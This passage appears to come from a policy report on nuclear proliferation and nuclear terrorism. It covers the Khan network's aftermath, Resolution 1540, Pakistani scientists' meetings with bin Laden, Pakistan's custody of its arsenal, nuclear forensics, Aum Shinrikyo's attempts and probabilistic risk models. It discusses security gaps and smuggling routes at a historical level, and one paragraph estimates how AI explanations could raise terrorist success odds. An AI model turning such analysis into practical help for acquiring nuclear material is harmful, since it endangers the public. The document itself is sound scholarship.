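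GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, judged the decision disproportionate. The cabinet had waited 16 months after the justice ministry learned of the weapon plans before it considered the risk, and at that point no specific danger existed. The United States had suggested that Switzerland hand the plans to a nuclear-weapon state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep their access, but the cabinet never discussed the suggestion. The government maintained that it had acted lawfully.

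On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 binders of copies of the seized documents in his own office's archive. Some of the documents were about building nuclear weapons. According to the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2010), the Swiss parliament's oversight committees, the police had copied their final report and its attachments for their own use in 2006 and asked the prosecutors whether they wanted a set. Someone at an administrative level said yes without telling the prosecutor in charge. The office put the binders in the archive to save space and forgot them. Copies of other case papers had also escaped the order because they had gone to two federal courts during appeals.

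The committees thought a careful check of who had copied what would have found the binders. The Swiss authorities missed them even though they were searching for bulky paper in their own buildings, under a cabinet order and with cooperative staff. Nobody had comparable control over the digital copies that the network's members may have made for themselves or for customers.

Crail mentions reports that the advanced design was also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, and a senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it. An official told Salon (2005) that the network had also prepared several electronic sets of the centrifuge drawings. Investigators had recovered only one full set, from Libya, and had no evidence that the others had been destroyed, the official said.

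No government has shown publicly that another customer used the missing files. After two decades this is somewhat reassuring, but a design file does not decay, and a buyer would have strong reason to conceal the purchase. The Swiss could truthfully report that they had destroyed the copies they knew about, but they could not have shown that no others existed, even if they had found the 39 binders in time.

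### Punishments

Musharraf pardoned Khan within a day of his confession and put him under house arrest. Pakistani investigators questioned around twenty other people with links to him but prosecuted none of them. Elsewhere, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people by early 2007. Sentences ranged from fines to just over seven years in prison, the longest for a German middleman who had supplied Pakistan. Khan's Dutch friend Henk Slebos, whose firms sent Pakistan an average of one shipment a week in the 1990s, was sentenced to four months in prison and a fine, and appealed. In *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, MacCalman (2016) still counted very few successful prosecutions.

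The courts had difficulty because suppliers could say they had sold ordinary industrial goods, and much of the evidence was abroad. Four governments did not answer German requests for legal assistance, and the United States did not respond to Swiss appeals for information. Intelligence agencies also wanted to protect their sources, who included some of the defendants.

Some suppliers didn't think they had done much wrong. Daniel Geiges, an engineer who worked on the South African part of the Libyan order, told the journalist Steve Coll that he was three years from retirement and could not risk making trouble. He added that at the rate his plant could produce uranium, Libya would have needed about 200 years to catch up with Israel. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, calls such arguments rationalisations of greed, but thinks they reveal a weakness in the nuclear order. Rules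 that let some countries have the bomb but not others give people an excuse to break them and governments an excuse to spend little on enforcing them.

### Interdiction and export controls

The US government launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, months before the BBC China sailed. Its members agree to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. The initiative is a set of activities with no organisation or dedicated budget.

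Albright and Hinderstein credit the initiative with the seizure at Taranto. That seems generous, since by their own account the seizure was an American and British intelligence operation with help from Italy and Germany. Those four governments could probably have done the same without the initiative. The missed Turkish parts also show the initiative's main limitation, since a navy can only stop cargo that someone has told it about.

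Export controls had failed in a more basic way. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports, but enforced them poorly. Their membership helped the smugglers, because other members shipped goods to them with almost no checks. Malaysia was outside the group and had the necessary factories but few controls. A dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reviewed, blamed weak export controls and fatalistic Western suppliers above all.

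In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that every member should adopt a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials block an item that is on no control list if they suspect it is meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule addresses Khan's practice of ordering goods just below the listed specifications, but it works only when an official has grounds for suspicion.

### Resolution 1540

The United States had proposed a Security Council resolution in September 2003, and the exposure of the network helped build support for it. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It binds every UN member, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan.

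Under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, states must not support non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must criminalize such attempts, as well as helping or financing them. They must also account for and protect sensitive material, police their borders and control exports. The resolution requires these controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" but defines neither word.

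Whether Khan acted alone matters under the resolution's test of lawful authority. If he did, he was the kind of person the resolution is aimed at, despite his government post. If his superiors approved a sale, he was acting for the state, and the resolution's ban on helping non-state actors would not have covered a sale to another government.

Most evidence of compliance with Resolution 1540 shows only that states have passed laws. Nearly all states have reported on their laws to a Security Council committee at least once, but the committee has no inspectors to check whether customs officers apply them. South Africa and Turkey had laws and international commitments when Khan's suppliers operated there. NTI found poor compliance with the physical protection treaty, which suggests that many states fall short of 1540 too. In 2006, Albright and Hinderstein warned that many well-meaning governments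 would need extensive help to write and enforce export laws.

RUSI's commentary finds that no network quite like Khan's has appeared since. Better controls may have helped, but there has also been little demand, because Iran and North Korea now buy components directly and build their own centrifuges. According to the commentary, North Korea is the most likely to succeed Khan as a seller, since it has already exported a reactor to Syria. Its leadership would probably approve any such sale, so a resolution that relies on governments to police their own citizens would do little to prevent it.

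## Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda

All of Khan's confirmed customers were governments, but two other Pakistanis came closer to helping a terrorist group. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, both retired from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, met Osama bin Laden in Kabul in August 2001 and discussed nuclear weapons with him.

The government of a nuclear-armed state could give terrorists a weapon or material, rogue officials could help them without orders, or terrorists could steal what they needed. Guards may be less effective against a rogue official than against a thief, because the official may be able to order them to open the gate. Mahmood and Majeed are best seen as rogue officials, although they had already left their posts and are not known to have supplied any material.

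### Al-Qaeda's search for uranium

Al-Qaeda first tried to buy uranium in late 1993 or early 1994, when bin Laden was living in Sudan. The public account comes mainly from Jamal al-Fadl, a member who defected in 1996, became a US informant and testified in a New York court in February 2001. He described a $1.5 million deal for uranium said to come from South Africa. He saw the writing on the container but not the contents, and later heard that the uranium was genuine. Even genuine uranium might not have been usable in a bomb, because natural uranium must first be enriched. Al-Qaeda showed no sign in later years of having weapons-usable material, so the sellers were quite possibly swindlers.

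Al-Qaeda kept looking for nuclear material. Abu Ubaidah al-Banshiri, one of the group's founders, drowned in a ferry accident on Lake Victoria in 1996, and senior members said he had been searching for it in southern Africa. In December 1998 bin Laden told *Time* magazine that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. By 1999 al-Qaeda had put an explosives expert, Abdel Aziz al-Masri, in charge of nuclear work in Afghanistan, though he was reportedly self-taught in the subject.

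The group knew it lacked expertise. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, another of its weapons researchers, Abu Khabab al-Masri, wrote a memo asking his superiors whether they could learn more "from our Pakistani friends who have great experience in this sphere," according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

### The charity and the Kabul meetings

*Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) reconstructs Mahmood's distinguished career from press reports and his own writings. He helped set up Pakistan's uranium enrichment project before Khan took it over. He later designed the Khushab reactor, which can make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year.

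He also supported the Taliban, which then ruled most of Afghanistan, and called Pakistan's nuclear capability "the property of a whole Ummah" (the worldwide Muslim community). Senior officials reportedly worried that he wanted Pakistan to produce weapons material for other Islamic countries. In March 1999 Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, recommended moving him to a desk job, and he left the commission soon afterwards. That same month the president gave him one of the country's highest civilian awards. Pakistan had recognised the danger and taken away his access to the reactor, but he kept his knowledge and contacts and was free to travel.

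In June 2000 he and Majeed, an expert on nuclear fuel, founded a charity called Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN) to do relief work in Afghanistan and attract investment there. Its board included retired military officers and industrialists. UTN printed textbooks and built a large flour mill, and it was one of the few charities approved by the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. It also planned to develop Afghan mines, including uranium deposits. Since its projects depended on the Taliban's permission, its directors would have found it hard to refuse a request from the Taliban or their guest bin Laden.

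According to Pakistani officials, the two scientists admitted talking with bin Laden, his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda members over two or three days. Bin Laden told them he had, or could get, radioactive material from an Uzbek militant group. They reportedly answered that nobody could make a nuclear weapon from that material. They described the conversations as academic and said they had provided no material or specific plans.

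The US government gave a more serious account that December, saying Mahmood had explained the infrastructure a nuclear weapons programme needs and the weapons' effects. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later wrote that Mahmood had also drawn a very rough sketch of a device. In Tenet's version, Mahmood warned that producing the fissile material would be too difficult for al-Qaeda, and bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had it.

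Mahmood told a Pakistani newspaper in March 2002 that he had never discussed nuclear weapons with bin Laden. He said he had asked for $3 million for development projects and that bin Laden had refused because his accounts were frozen. By then Mahmood had failed about six lie detector tests, and he blamed the results on his age and health. These tests are unreliable, but his denial also contradicts what he reportedly told his interrogators.

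### What the two men could have supplied

Pakistani officials said that neither man had worked on the weapons themselves, so neither could have told al-Qaeda anything important. One official put the chance that they had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "less than zero". He was very probably right about finished weapons, but Albright and Higgins thought the claim that the men had nothing important to tell was especially weak. Specialists who have never designed a weapon can still know the steps a programme must take, the equipment it needs and the companies that sell it. Mahmood had run a large secret project that depended on smuggled imports, and he could have introduced al-Qaeda to colleagues who knew more about weapons.

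The two men had no weapons-usable material to supply, so even with their help al-Qaeda would have had to get it from abroad.

A longer collaboration would have been more dangerous. Albright and Higgins feared that al-Qaeda and the Taliban could have developed a "quasi-national program", in which a government would provide territory and certify suspicious imports as civilian. A group that works openly under a friendly government has some of a state's advantages, so judging it only by its membership and budget would underestimate it. The US invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 ended this possibility when UTN had worked there for little more than a year.

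### How the investigation proceeded

The CIA heard of the meetings from informants and told Pakistan. Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb* summarises Tenet's account, in which Pakistani interrogators deferred to the UTN directors because of their social standing and learned little. A Western intelligence service then gave the CIA information that "helped break the case open". Pakistan detained Mahmood, Majeed and other directors on 23 October 2001 at Washington's request.

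After the Taliban lost Kabul on 13 November, journalists and soldiers searched UTN's offices. They found notes on basic nuclear physics, documents about anthrax, and a plan to kidnap an American attaché. Mahmood and Majeed changed their stories when interrogators confronted them with the evidence.

Tenet flew to Islamabad to press President Musharraf, who at first objected that "men in caves can't do this" and that his best nuclear expert, A.Q. Khan, had assured him there was no danger. Musharraf then agreed to act. Khan's network signed its contract for Libyan centrifuge parts the following month, though according to Tenet it had rejected approaches from al-Qaeda.

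On 20 December the United States froze the assets of UTN and three of its directors, and the UN Security Council followed. Pakistani investigators concluded that Mahmood and Majeed had broken their oath of secrecy, for which a court could have sentenced them to seven years in prison. But in January 2002 the government decided not to prosecute, reportedly because a trial would be embarrassing and might reveal nuclear secrets. It kept the two men under a form of house arrest instead.

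The United States wanted to question two other scientists, Suleiman Asad and Mohammed Ali Mukhtar, who had long experience at secret nuclear sites. Pakistan replied that it had sent them to Myanmar on a research project and did not want to interrupt their work. Its officials feared that American interrogators would use the inquiry to learn about Pakistan's weapons. That fear was reasonable, but it kept foreign governments from finding out how many specialists had been in contact with al-Qaeda.

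*Case Study*, a chapter of a US presidential commission's 2005 report, compares what American intelligence believed before the invasion of Afghanistan with what soldiers found there. Analysts had judged it unlikely that al-Qaeda had a nuclear device or enough material for one, and by May 2002 government experts had still found no credible evidence of either. But the commission also found that the analysts had no hard data when they judged that bin Laden lacked a device, so being right gave little reason to trust their next judgement.

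### Pakistan's custody reforms

Pakistan had begun to tighten control of its nuclear program before the Kabul meetings. In February 2000 it created a National Command Authority to oversee its nuclear forces, with the army-led Strategic Plans Division as its secretariat. Until then, Khan's laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission had largely supervised themselves. The division gradually took over their security and oversight, and the UTN and Khan affairs gave it strong reasons to extend its authority over scientists.

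The division introduced personnel reliability programmes, which repeatedly check the backgrounds of people in sensitive posts. Investigators look at an employee's finances, family, contacts and political or religious views, because any of these may give him a reason to help an outsider. The division also monitors people who have retired from such posts. That monitoring would have been the relevant control on Mahmood, whom the authorities had already identified as a risk when they let him go.

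Such checks are difficult in a country where many people are devout and many sympathise with militants to some degree. Rejecting everyone with strong religious views would exclude much of the workforce, but checking only for membership of a banned group would miss someone like Mahmood, who openly ran a legal charity.

The division has also expanded its own guard force to many thousands of people. Between 2001 and 2007, the United States contributed almost $100 million for training in the United States and for equipment such as night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. Pakistan accepted the help but would not let Americans visit its weapons sites, so they could not see how their equipment was being used. At Obninsk, by contrast, American specialists had helped count the uranium.

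### Attacks on bases and the dispersal of weapons

Militants have repeatedly fought their way into Pakistani military sites. In October 2009 they entered the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi and took hostages. In May 2011 a small group held out for about 16 hours at the Mehran naval air base in Karachi and destroyed two patrol aircraft, apparently with inside knowledge of the base. In September 2014 serving naval officers were among a group that tried to seize a frigate. None of these attackers is known to have reached a nuclear weapon, and different forces guard the nuclear sites, but the attacks show that military screening had missed some extremists.

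Weapons are also more exposed to theft when they move. Pakistan is thought to store its warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft in peacetime, which makes it harder for a thief to get a usable weapon. In a crisis, Pakistan would probably assemble the weapons and disperse them so that India could not destroy them all at once. More people would then have custody of complete weapons, at sites less well defended than a permanent store.

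Pakistan also fears that the United States might try to seize its arsenal. It reportedly moved weapons to new secret locations soon after the September 2001 attacks. According to American press reports in 2011, it sometimes transported nuclear components in ordinary vans to avoid attention. Pakistan rejected these reports, but protecting weapons against another state can weaken protection against terrorists, because a heavily guarded convoy, which would deter a gang, is easier for a foreign intelligence service to track.

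Pakistani officials reply that critics have predicted disaster for decades and that no one is known to have stolen a weapon or any weapons-usable material from the country. This record is some evidence of good security, especially after so much violence, though no such thefts were publicly known in the Soviet Union either. In NTI's 2020 index, Pakistan improved more than any other country with weapons-usable material, largely because of new security regulations.

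American officials have given conflicting assessments. In October 2022 President Biden called Pakistan possibly one of the most dangerous nations in the world, and within days the State Department expressed confidence in its ability to secure its nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) cites economic collapse in Pakistan as one event that could lead to a loss of control. Pakistan's reforms make a repeat of the Mahmood case less likely, but they depend on the army staying united and being able to pay its guards.

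### Whether a government would hand over a weapon

The American Academy expects fear of retaliation to stop a hostile government from giving terrorists a weapon. Lieber and Press (2013) make a similar argument in detail in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. A leader who doesn't fear retaliation could launch the attack directly, so a terrorist intermediary is useful only if it hides the sponsor. To retaliate, the attacked country would have to identify the terrorist group and then trace its supplier, and Lieber and Press think it would do both.

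The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* describes a study that used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2008 to test whether investigators can identify the group behind an attack. The study found that deadlier attacks were more often traced to a perpetrator.

| Attacks | Share attributed to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to four deaths, worldwide | 40 per cent |
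| More than 100 deaths, worldwide | 73 per cent |
| Ten or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97 per cent |

The 97 per cent is an encouraging precedent, but it is not the probability of solving a nuclear attack. Governments investigate harder when more people die, and after a nuclear attack they would use every means they had. But many groups want credit for their attacks, whereas a group protecting its nuclear supplier would have good reason to keep quiet. Worldwide, more than a quarter of the deadliest attacks also went unattributed.

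The attribution rates concern the group, not any government behind it. To trace a group to its sponsor, Lieber and Press rely on the small number of possible suppliers. Few countries sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and in 2013 they counted Pakistan as the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material for one. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that a government would entrust a nuclear attack only to a group it knew well. Pakistan would not choose Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would not choose the Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba. Choosing a familiar group for its reliability would also help investigators find the sponsor.

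More states could be suspected of giving terrorists nuclear material now than in 2013. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and Iran has accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent. There are still few suspects, but investigators could no longer assume that a state sponsor of terrorism with nuclear material must be Pakistan.

States commonly arm proxies. Iran supports Hezbollah and Hamas, and Roecker notes that Pakistan has supported Lashkar-e-Taiba and the Haqqani Network, an Afghan militant group. A deliberate nuclear transfer is less attractive because the sponsor would suffer retaliation for the decisions of a group it does not fully control. But years of cooperation give militants personal contacts among intelligence officers, which could help a rogue official find a customer.

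### What nuclear forensics can establish

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material, or of the debris from an explosion, to find out where it came from. Laboratories measure the proportions of different isotopes and look for impurities, which depend on the ore, the reactor or the enrichment process. They then compare the results with known samples. The method can rule out many sources, but identifying one is harder if its government has never shared samples of its military material.

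The National Academies consider forensics an important deterrent, but warn that a government could alter a weapon, or build one specially, to hide its origin or implicate another country. Laboratory work also takes time, and leaders would face demands to retaliate before it was finished. Lieber and Press accept that American forensics has gaps, but argue that attribution depends mainly on informants, intercepted calls and ordinary police work, which would still be effective if someone had tampered with the bomb. They also doubt that an attacked government would wait for proof, and ask whether uncertainty would restrain Israel if Hezbollah attacked it with a weapon that Iran was suspected of supplying.

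That is a good argument for deterrence, because a sponsor has to fear even a government that is unsure. It is less reassuring for an innocent country that is the main suspect. Lieber and Press note that fear of a nuclear handover was a key justification for invading Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Even a perfect match would show only where the material was made, not whether a president had ordered a transfer, a scientist had arranged it or a guard had stolen the material. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds Lieber and Press persuasive but notes that they assume the material would come from a state rather than an individual such as Khan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) also accepts that a deliberate transfer is highly unlikely, and considers theft the more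 realistic danger. These objections don't refute the argument, but they limit it to deliberate transfers, the route governments were already least likely to take. Pakistan's government did not want its scientists advising bin Laden, and the threat of retaliation against Pakistan did not stop Mahmood from going to Kabul.

A threat of punishment could also cover carelessness. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* considers how to discourage governments from authorising a transfer and how to encourage them to prevent security breaches. Leaders who expect punishment for an attack with their stolen material have a stronger reason to guard it. After a theft, however, the same threat gives them a reason to conceal it when other countries most need to know what is missing.

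## Aum Shinrikyo and why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon

The threat of retaliation works best on leaders who want to survive. It would have had little effect on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that nuclear war between Japan and the United States would bring on Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. In the early 1990s Aum tried to buy a nuclear weapon and looked into building one. Both efforts failed, and on 20 March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway instead, killing 14 people.

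RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) says that Aum and al-Qaeda showed more commitment to getting nuclear weapons than any other terrorist group, and both failed. Analysts disagree about why. Some think weapons material was too hard to get, others that a bomb requires too many steps to go right, and others that hardly any group wants to explode one. Better guarding of weapons material would do much more to prevent nuclear terrorism if Aum failed for lack of material than if it would have failed anyway.

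### Aum's approaches in Russia

More than 300 of Aum's followers were scientists, with degrees in fields such as medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering. Aum attracted them with well-equipped laboratories and the freedom to choose their own research. RAND considers many of them second-rate and says none was clearly a nuclear physicist.

The cult opened a Russian branch in 1991. The fullest public account of its work there is the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report that drew on cult documents, government sources and interviews. It cites a Russian parliamentary committee's estimate of 35,000 followers in Russia, about twice as many as in Japan. In March 1992 Asahara flew to Moscow with 300 followers and met the vice-president, the speaker of parliament and Oleg Lobov, a senior official close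 to the government's security apparatus. Press reports claimed that Aum paid Lobov between $500,000 and $100 million. Lobov admitted meeting the cult's leaders but said they had duped him.

Kiyohide Hayakawa, who ran Aum's arms purchases, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent 180 days there. He helped the cult buy a military helicopter. Police later found the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" in his papers, followed by several prices, including $15 million, according to RAND. The Senate staff could not tell whether the prices came from real negotiations or were only notes.

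Aum also looked for recruits at the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow nuclear research centre. The Senate staff visited and confirmed that one employee belonged to the cult. RAND, citing congressional investigators, says that Aum recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists, but the staff report confirms only the one employee and does not give his job. The institute had poorly guarded weapons-usable uranium, but there is no public evidence that Aum asked him to steal anything.

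Russian officials seem to have been cautious when the cult raised nuclear matters, and the nuclear energy minister refused to meet its representatives in 1993. RAND suggests officials may have suspected a foreign intelligence operation or feared the consequences of selling to a foreign sect. It concludes that the officials were less corrupt and Russian nuclear material was more secure than many Western analysts had claimed.

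The point about officials is reasonable, but the point about material is hard to reconcile with the thefts of those years. While Hayakawa was trying to buy weapons in Moscow, thieves in Podolsk and near Murmansk had highly enriched uranium and could not find a buyer. Aum had money and would have wanted the uranium, but as far as anyone knows, the group and the thieves never met.

### The sheep station in Western Australia

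Aum also considered making its own nuclear material. Naruto Noda, a former member of the cult's science ministry, says in Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025) that discussions about developing a weapon began around the start of 1993. That April, Hayakawa and two companions toured remote properties in Western Australia. In June, a front company bought Banjawarn, a 500,000-acre sheep station with a known uranium deposit, for about $400,000. Aum then bought eight mining leases and asked a geologist about exporting the ore in drums.

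Asahara arrived in September with 24 followers and so much equipment that the cult paid more than $20,000 for excess baggage. Customs officers searched the whole party and found acid in containers labeled hand soap. A court fined two members about $1,750 each. When Asahara and others applied to return in October, the immigration department refused them visas on the advice of the federal police. Two members later moved to the property, but the manager they hired never saw them look for minerals. RAND says the cult found little uranium.

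A rich uranium deposit would not have helped much, because Aum had no enrichment plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reports that the cult stole confidential documents on enriching uranium with lasers, a method that even governments have struggled to use on a large scale. Carnegie describes much of Aum's nuclear effort as poorly focused but considers the pursuit of Russian material more serious.

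Aum got further with a legitimate supplier. In August 1993 it asked Zygo, a Connecticut company, for a price on a laser measuring system with both commercial and nuclear uses. US rules banned exports of the machine to countries such as Libya and Iran, but Aum was based in Japan. Zygo became suspicious anyway and contacted the export authorities, and the sale fell through.

### Why Aum turned to sarin

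The chemical programme was already well ahead. Aum produced sarin in 1993 and tested it on sheep at Banjawarn, where investigators later found traces of it near 29 carcasses. In June 1994 the cult used sarin in Matsumoto, Japan. Shortly afterwards it put the sheep station up for sale and accepted almost $165,000 less than it had paid.

RAND attributes Aum's choice of sarin over a nuclear weapon partly to a deadline. Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and he risked losing his followers' faith if nothing happened. A nuclear weapon could not have been ready in time, but sarin was. RAND also thinks that the cult's leaders came to see how hard a nuclear weapon would be to build.

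Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) put more weight on the cult's own faults, including fantastical thinking and capricious leadership. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* also notes short attention spans and a tendency to neglect technical problems. A more patient group with the same money might have got further, so Aum's failure is weak evidence about what such a group could do.

Aum's case is better evidence about where attempts fail. The group never had any weapons-usable material, so it never had to turn material into a weapon. Guards played little part in its failure to get material, because it is not known to have attempted a theft. Officials who refused to sell, a suspicious company and the difficulty of finding a thief with uranium seem to have mattered more.

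### Denial and Bunn's model

Graham Allison and Matthew Bunn, both of Harvard, are leading advocates of the view that controlling nuclear material is decisive. Allison argues that nuclear terrorism is preventable because the world's stock of this material is finite and governments can lock it up. In the mid-2000s, neither thought governments had done so. Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not.

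Bunn's (2006) *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* sets out a way to build such an estimate. It starts with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one, and the yearly chance that each makes a serious attempt. An attempt can take one of four routes, each with its own chance of success. The group then has to turn what it obtained into a working device, deliver it and detonate it.

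Bunn chose these values for the four routes as an illustration.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five obtains a weapon or enough material for one. Bunn gives the group a 0.4 chance of producing a working device and a 0.7 chance of delivering it:

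chance that an attempt ends in an attack = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

He assumes two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in any year. That gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade:

chance of at least one attack in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.29

By coincidence, this is also the average answer Senator Richard Lugar received when he polled security experts in 2005. Bunn does not treat the match as confirming his estimate. He says the risk cannot be calculated reliably, that informed estimates for the next ten years ranged from 1 to 50 per cent, and that readers who disagree with his numbers should try their own. Changing a single input in the same formula gives these results.

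| Change to Bunn's example | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29 per cent |
| No state ever supplies a group | 28 per cent |
| Insider thefts succeed half as often | 23 per cent |
| One group instead of two | 16 per cent |
| Half the chance of producing a working device | 16 per cent |
| Each group has a 0.1 chance of an attempt per year instead of 0.3 | 11 per cent |

Bunn's estimate barely changes if deliberate supply by a state is ruled out, but it depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. He counts three to six known attempts in the fifteen years before he wrote. If there were no others, he says, each group's chance of making an attempt in a given year would be 0.1 to 0.2. His figure of 0.3 assumes that a substantial number went undetected.

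Improved security reduces risk more when it affects several inputs at once. Bunn considers upgrades that halve the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut black-market success by 40 per cent and discourage a fifth of attempts. By his formula, these upgrades lower the ten-year risk from 29 to about 14 per cent.

Bunn assumes that a few groups make a few attempts and choose the weakest targets they can find, whereas earlier modelers assumed that risk grew with the number of sites or the amount of material. If he is right, extra guards at a well-protected site do little to reduce the risk while a badly protected site remains elsewhere, and the holder with the weakest security largely determines the risk for everyone.

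This is a strong argument about where to spend money but a weaker explanation of why no attack has happened, as Bunn acknowledges. When he wrote, some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, which terrorists could easily have overcome. Yet he found no confirmed terrorist attack on a nuclear site or transport that was clearly meant to steal weapons or material. The lack of attacks therefore can't be credited to guards defeating them, though some groups may have been deterred because they assumed security was better than it was.

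Distrust in the black market also seems to have provided some protection. In a passage of his paper reprinted in BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, Bunn says that buyer and seller must each fear that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. That fear can keep a group from getting material even if security has not improved at the site it came from.

### Difficulty and Mueller's twenty hurdles

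The political scientist John Mueller thinks people who worry about nuclear terrorism greatly underestimate how much has to go right. A group must find material, get it out undetected, recruit specialists it can trust, build a device in secret and deliver it, and a failure at any point can end the plot. He lists about twenty hurdles. If a group has an even chance at each, its chance of clearing them all is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

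Michael Levi argues that border detectors, informants and technical problems may each be unreliable, but together they can stop most plots because terrorists have to get past all of them. A security measure that catches one plot in three is therefore worth having.

Multiplying probabilities is the right approach, and Bunn does it too, but a small change in the probability of clearing each hurdle has an enormous effect on the result.

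| Chance at each of twenty hurdles | Chance of clearing all of them |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 70 per cent | about 1 in 1,250 |
| 80 per cent | about 1 in 87 |
| 90 per cent | about 1 in 8 |

Bunn's estimate of 5.6 per cent per attempt is equivalent to a group having about an 87 per cent chance of clearing each of twenty hurdles. The two men's estimates differ by a factor of more than 50,000 because Bunn's implies that a typical hurdle stops about one in eight of the groups that reach it, while the other assumes it stops half. No one has measured the proportion stopped at any of the hurdles.

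Mueller's calculation also treats the hurdles as independent, meaning that clearing one doesn't change a group's chances of clearing the next. Suppose one group in ten is highly competent and clears any hurdle 90 per cent of the time, while the other nine clear any hurdle about 46 per cent of the time. The average chance of clearing a single hurdle is about 50 per cent. But the competent group clears all twenty about one time in eight, so the average chance of success across all ten groups is about 1 in 80 instead of one in a million. A group that has already obtained material and smuggled it home is probably one of the competent ones.

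Help from a government would violate the assumption even more, because the government could remove many hurdles at once by providing material, specialists and a safe place to work. The National Academies note that such a government would not need nuclear weapons of its own, as long as it could produce the material and knew how to build a device. Since no terrorist group can realistically enrich uranium or produce plutonium, any group that succeeds will need a state that either helps it or fails to control its own nuclear material.

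Hurdles can also depend on each other in ways that support Mueller, since hiding better may make a group worse at engineering. Danzig (2011) found that Aum's leaders did most of the key work on chemical and biological weapons themselves, which made the work easier to keep secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. He also found that even intermittent police pressure, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted the work.

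The one-in-a-million figure assumes a single attempt, with one try at each hurdle. A hundred separate attempts would raise the chance of a success only to about one in ten thousand. Retrying individual hurdles matters much more. With three tries at each, a group's chance per hurdle would rise from 50 to 87.5 per cent, and its chance of clearing all twenty to about 7 per cent. A group could look for another seller after being swindled, as al-Qaeda did, but it probably could not try again after the police had arrested its members. The true figure depends on how many failures allow another try.

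The difficulty of designing a bomb is a poor barrier against a group with good physicists. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public information. The laboratory concluded that they had succeeded, but they did not have to obtain fissile material, build a device or hide from the police.

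AI models that explain technical subjects could lower the same kind of hurdle. In Bunn's example, raising the chance of producing a working device from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the ten-year risk from 29 to 41 per cent. But if groups obtained material only a tenth as often as he assumes, the same improvement would raise the risk from about 3 to 5 per cent. Technical advice is therefore most dangerous when material is easy to get, and Lackner and Kara still treated access to material as the main obstacle in 2025. In 2024, the National Academies were mainly concerned that terrorists could use AI to spread false information and make an attack more frightening.

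### Whether terrorists want a nuclear weapon

Most terrorist groups are not known to have sought a nuclear weapon. Bunn thinks one can reasonably argue that no group with any chance of success wanted one before the late 1980s, when Aum and al-Qaeda began to take shape. He put the number of such groups in 2006 at one or two. On this view, terrorists have not carried out a nuclear attack mainly because almost none of them have tried.

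Terrorist groups have practical reasons not to pursue nuclear weapons. The National Academies point out that leaders who send others to die usually want to survive and keep their cause alive. These leaders may also fear that breaking the taboo on nuclear weapons would damage their reputation. Conventional attacks are cheaper and far more likely to work, so a rational leader might ignore nuclear weapons even without a moral objection to them.

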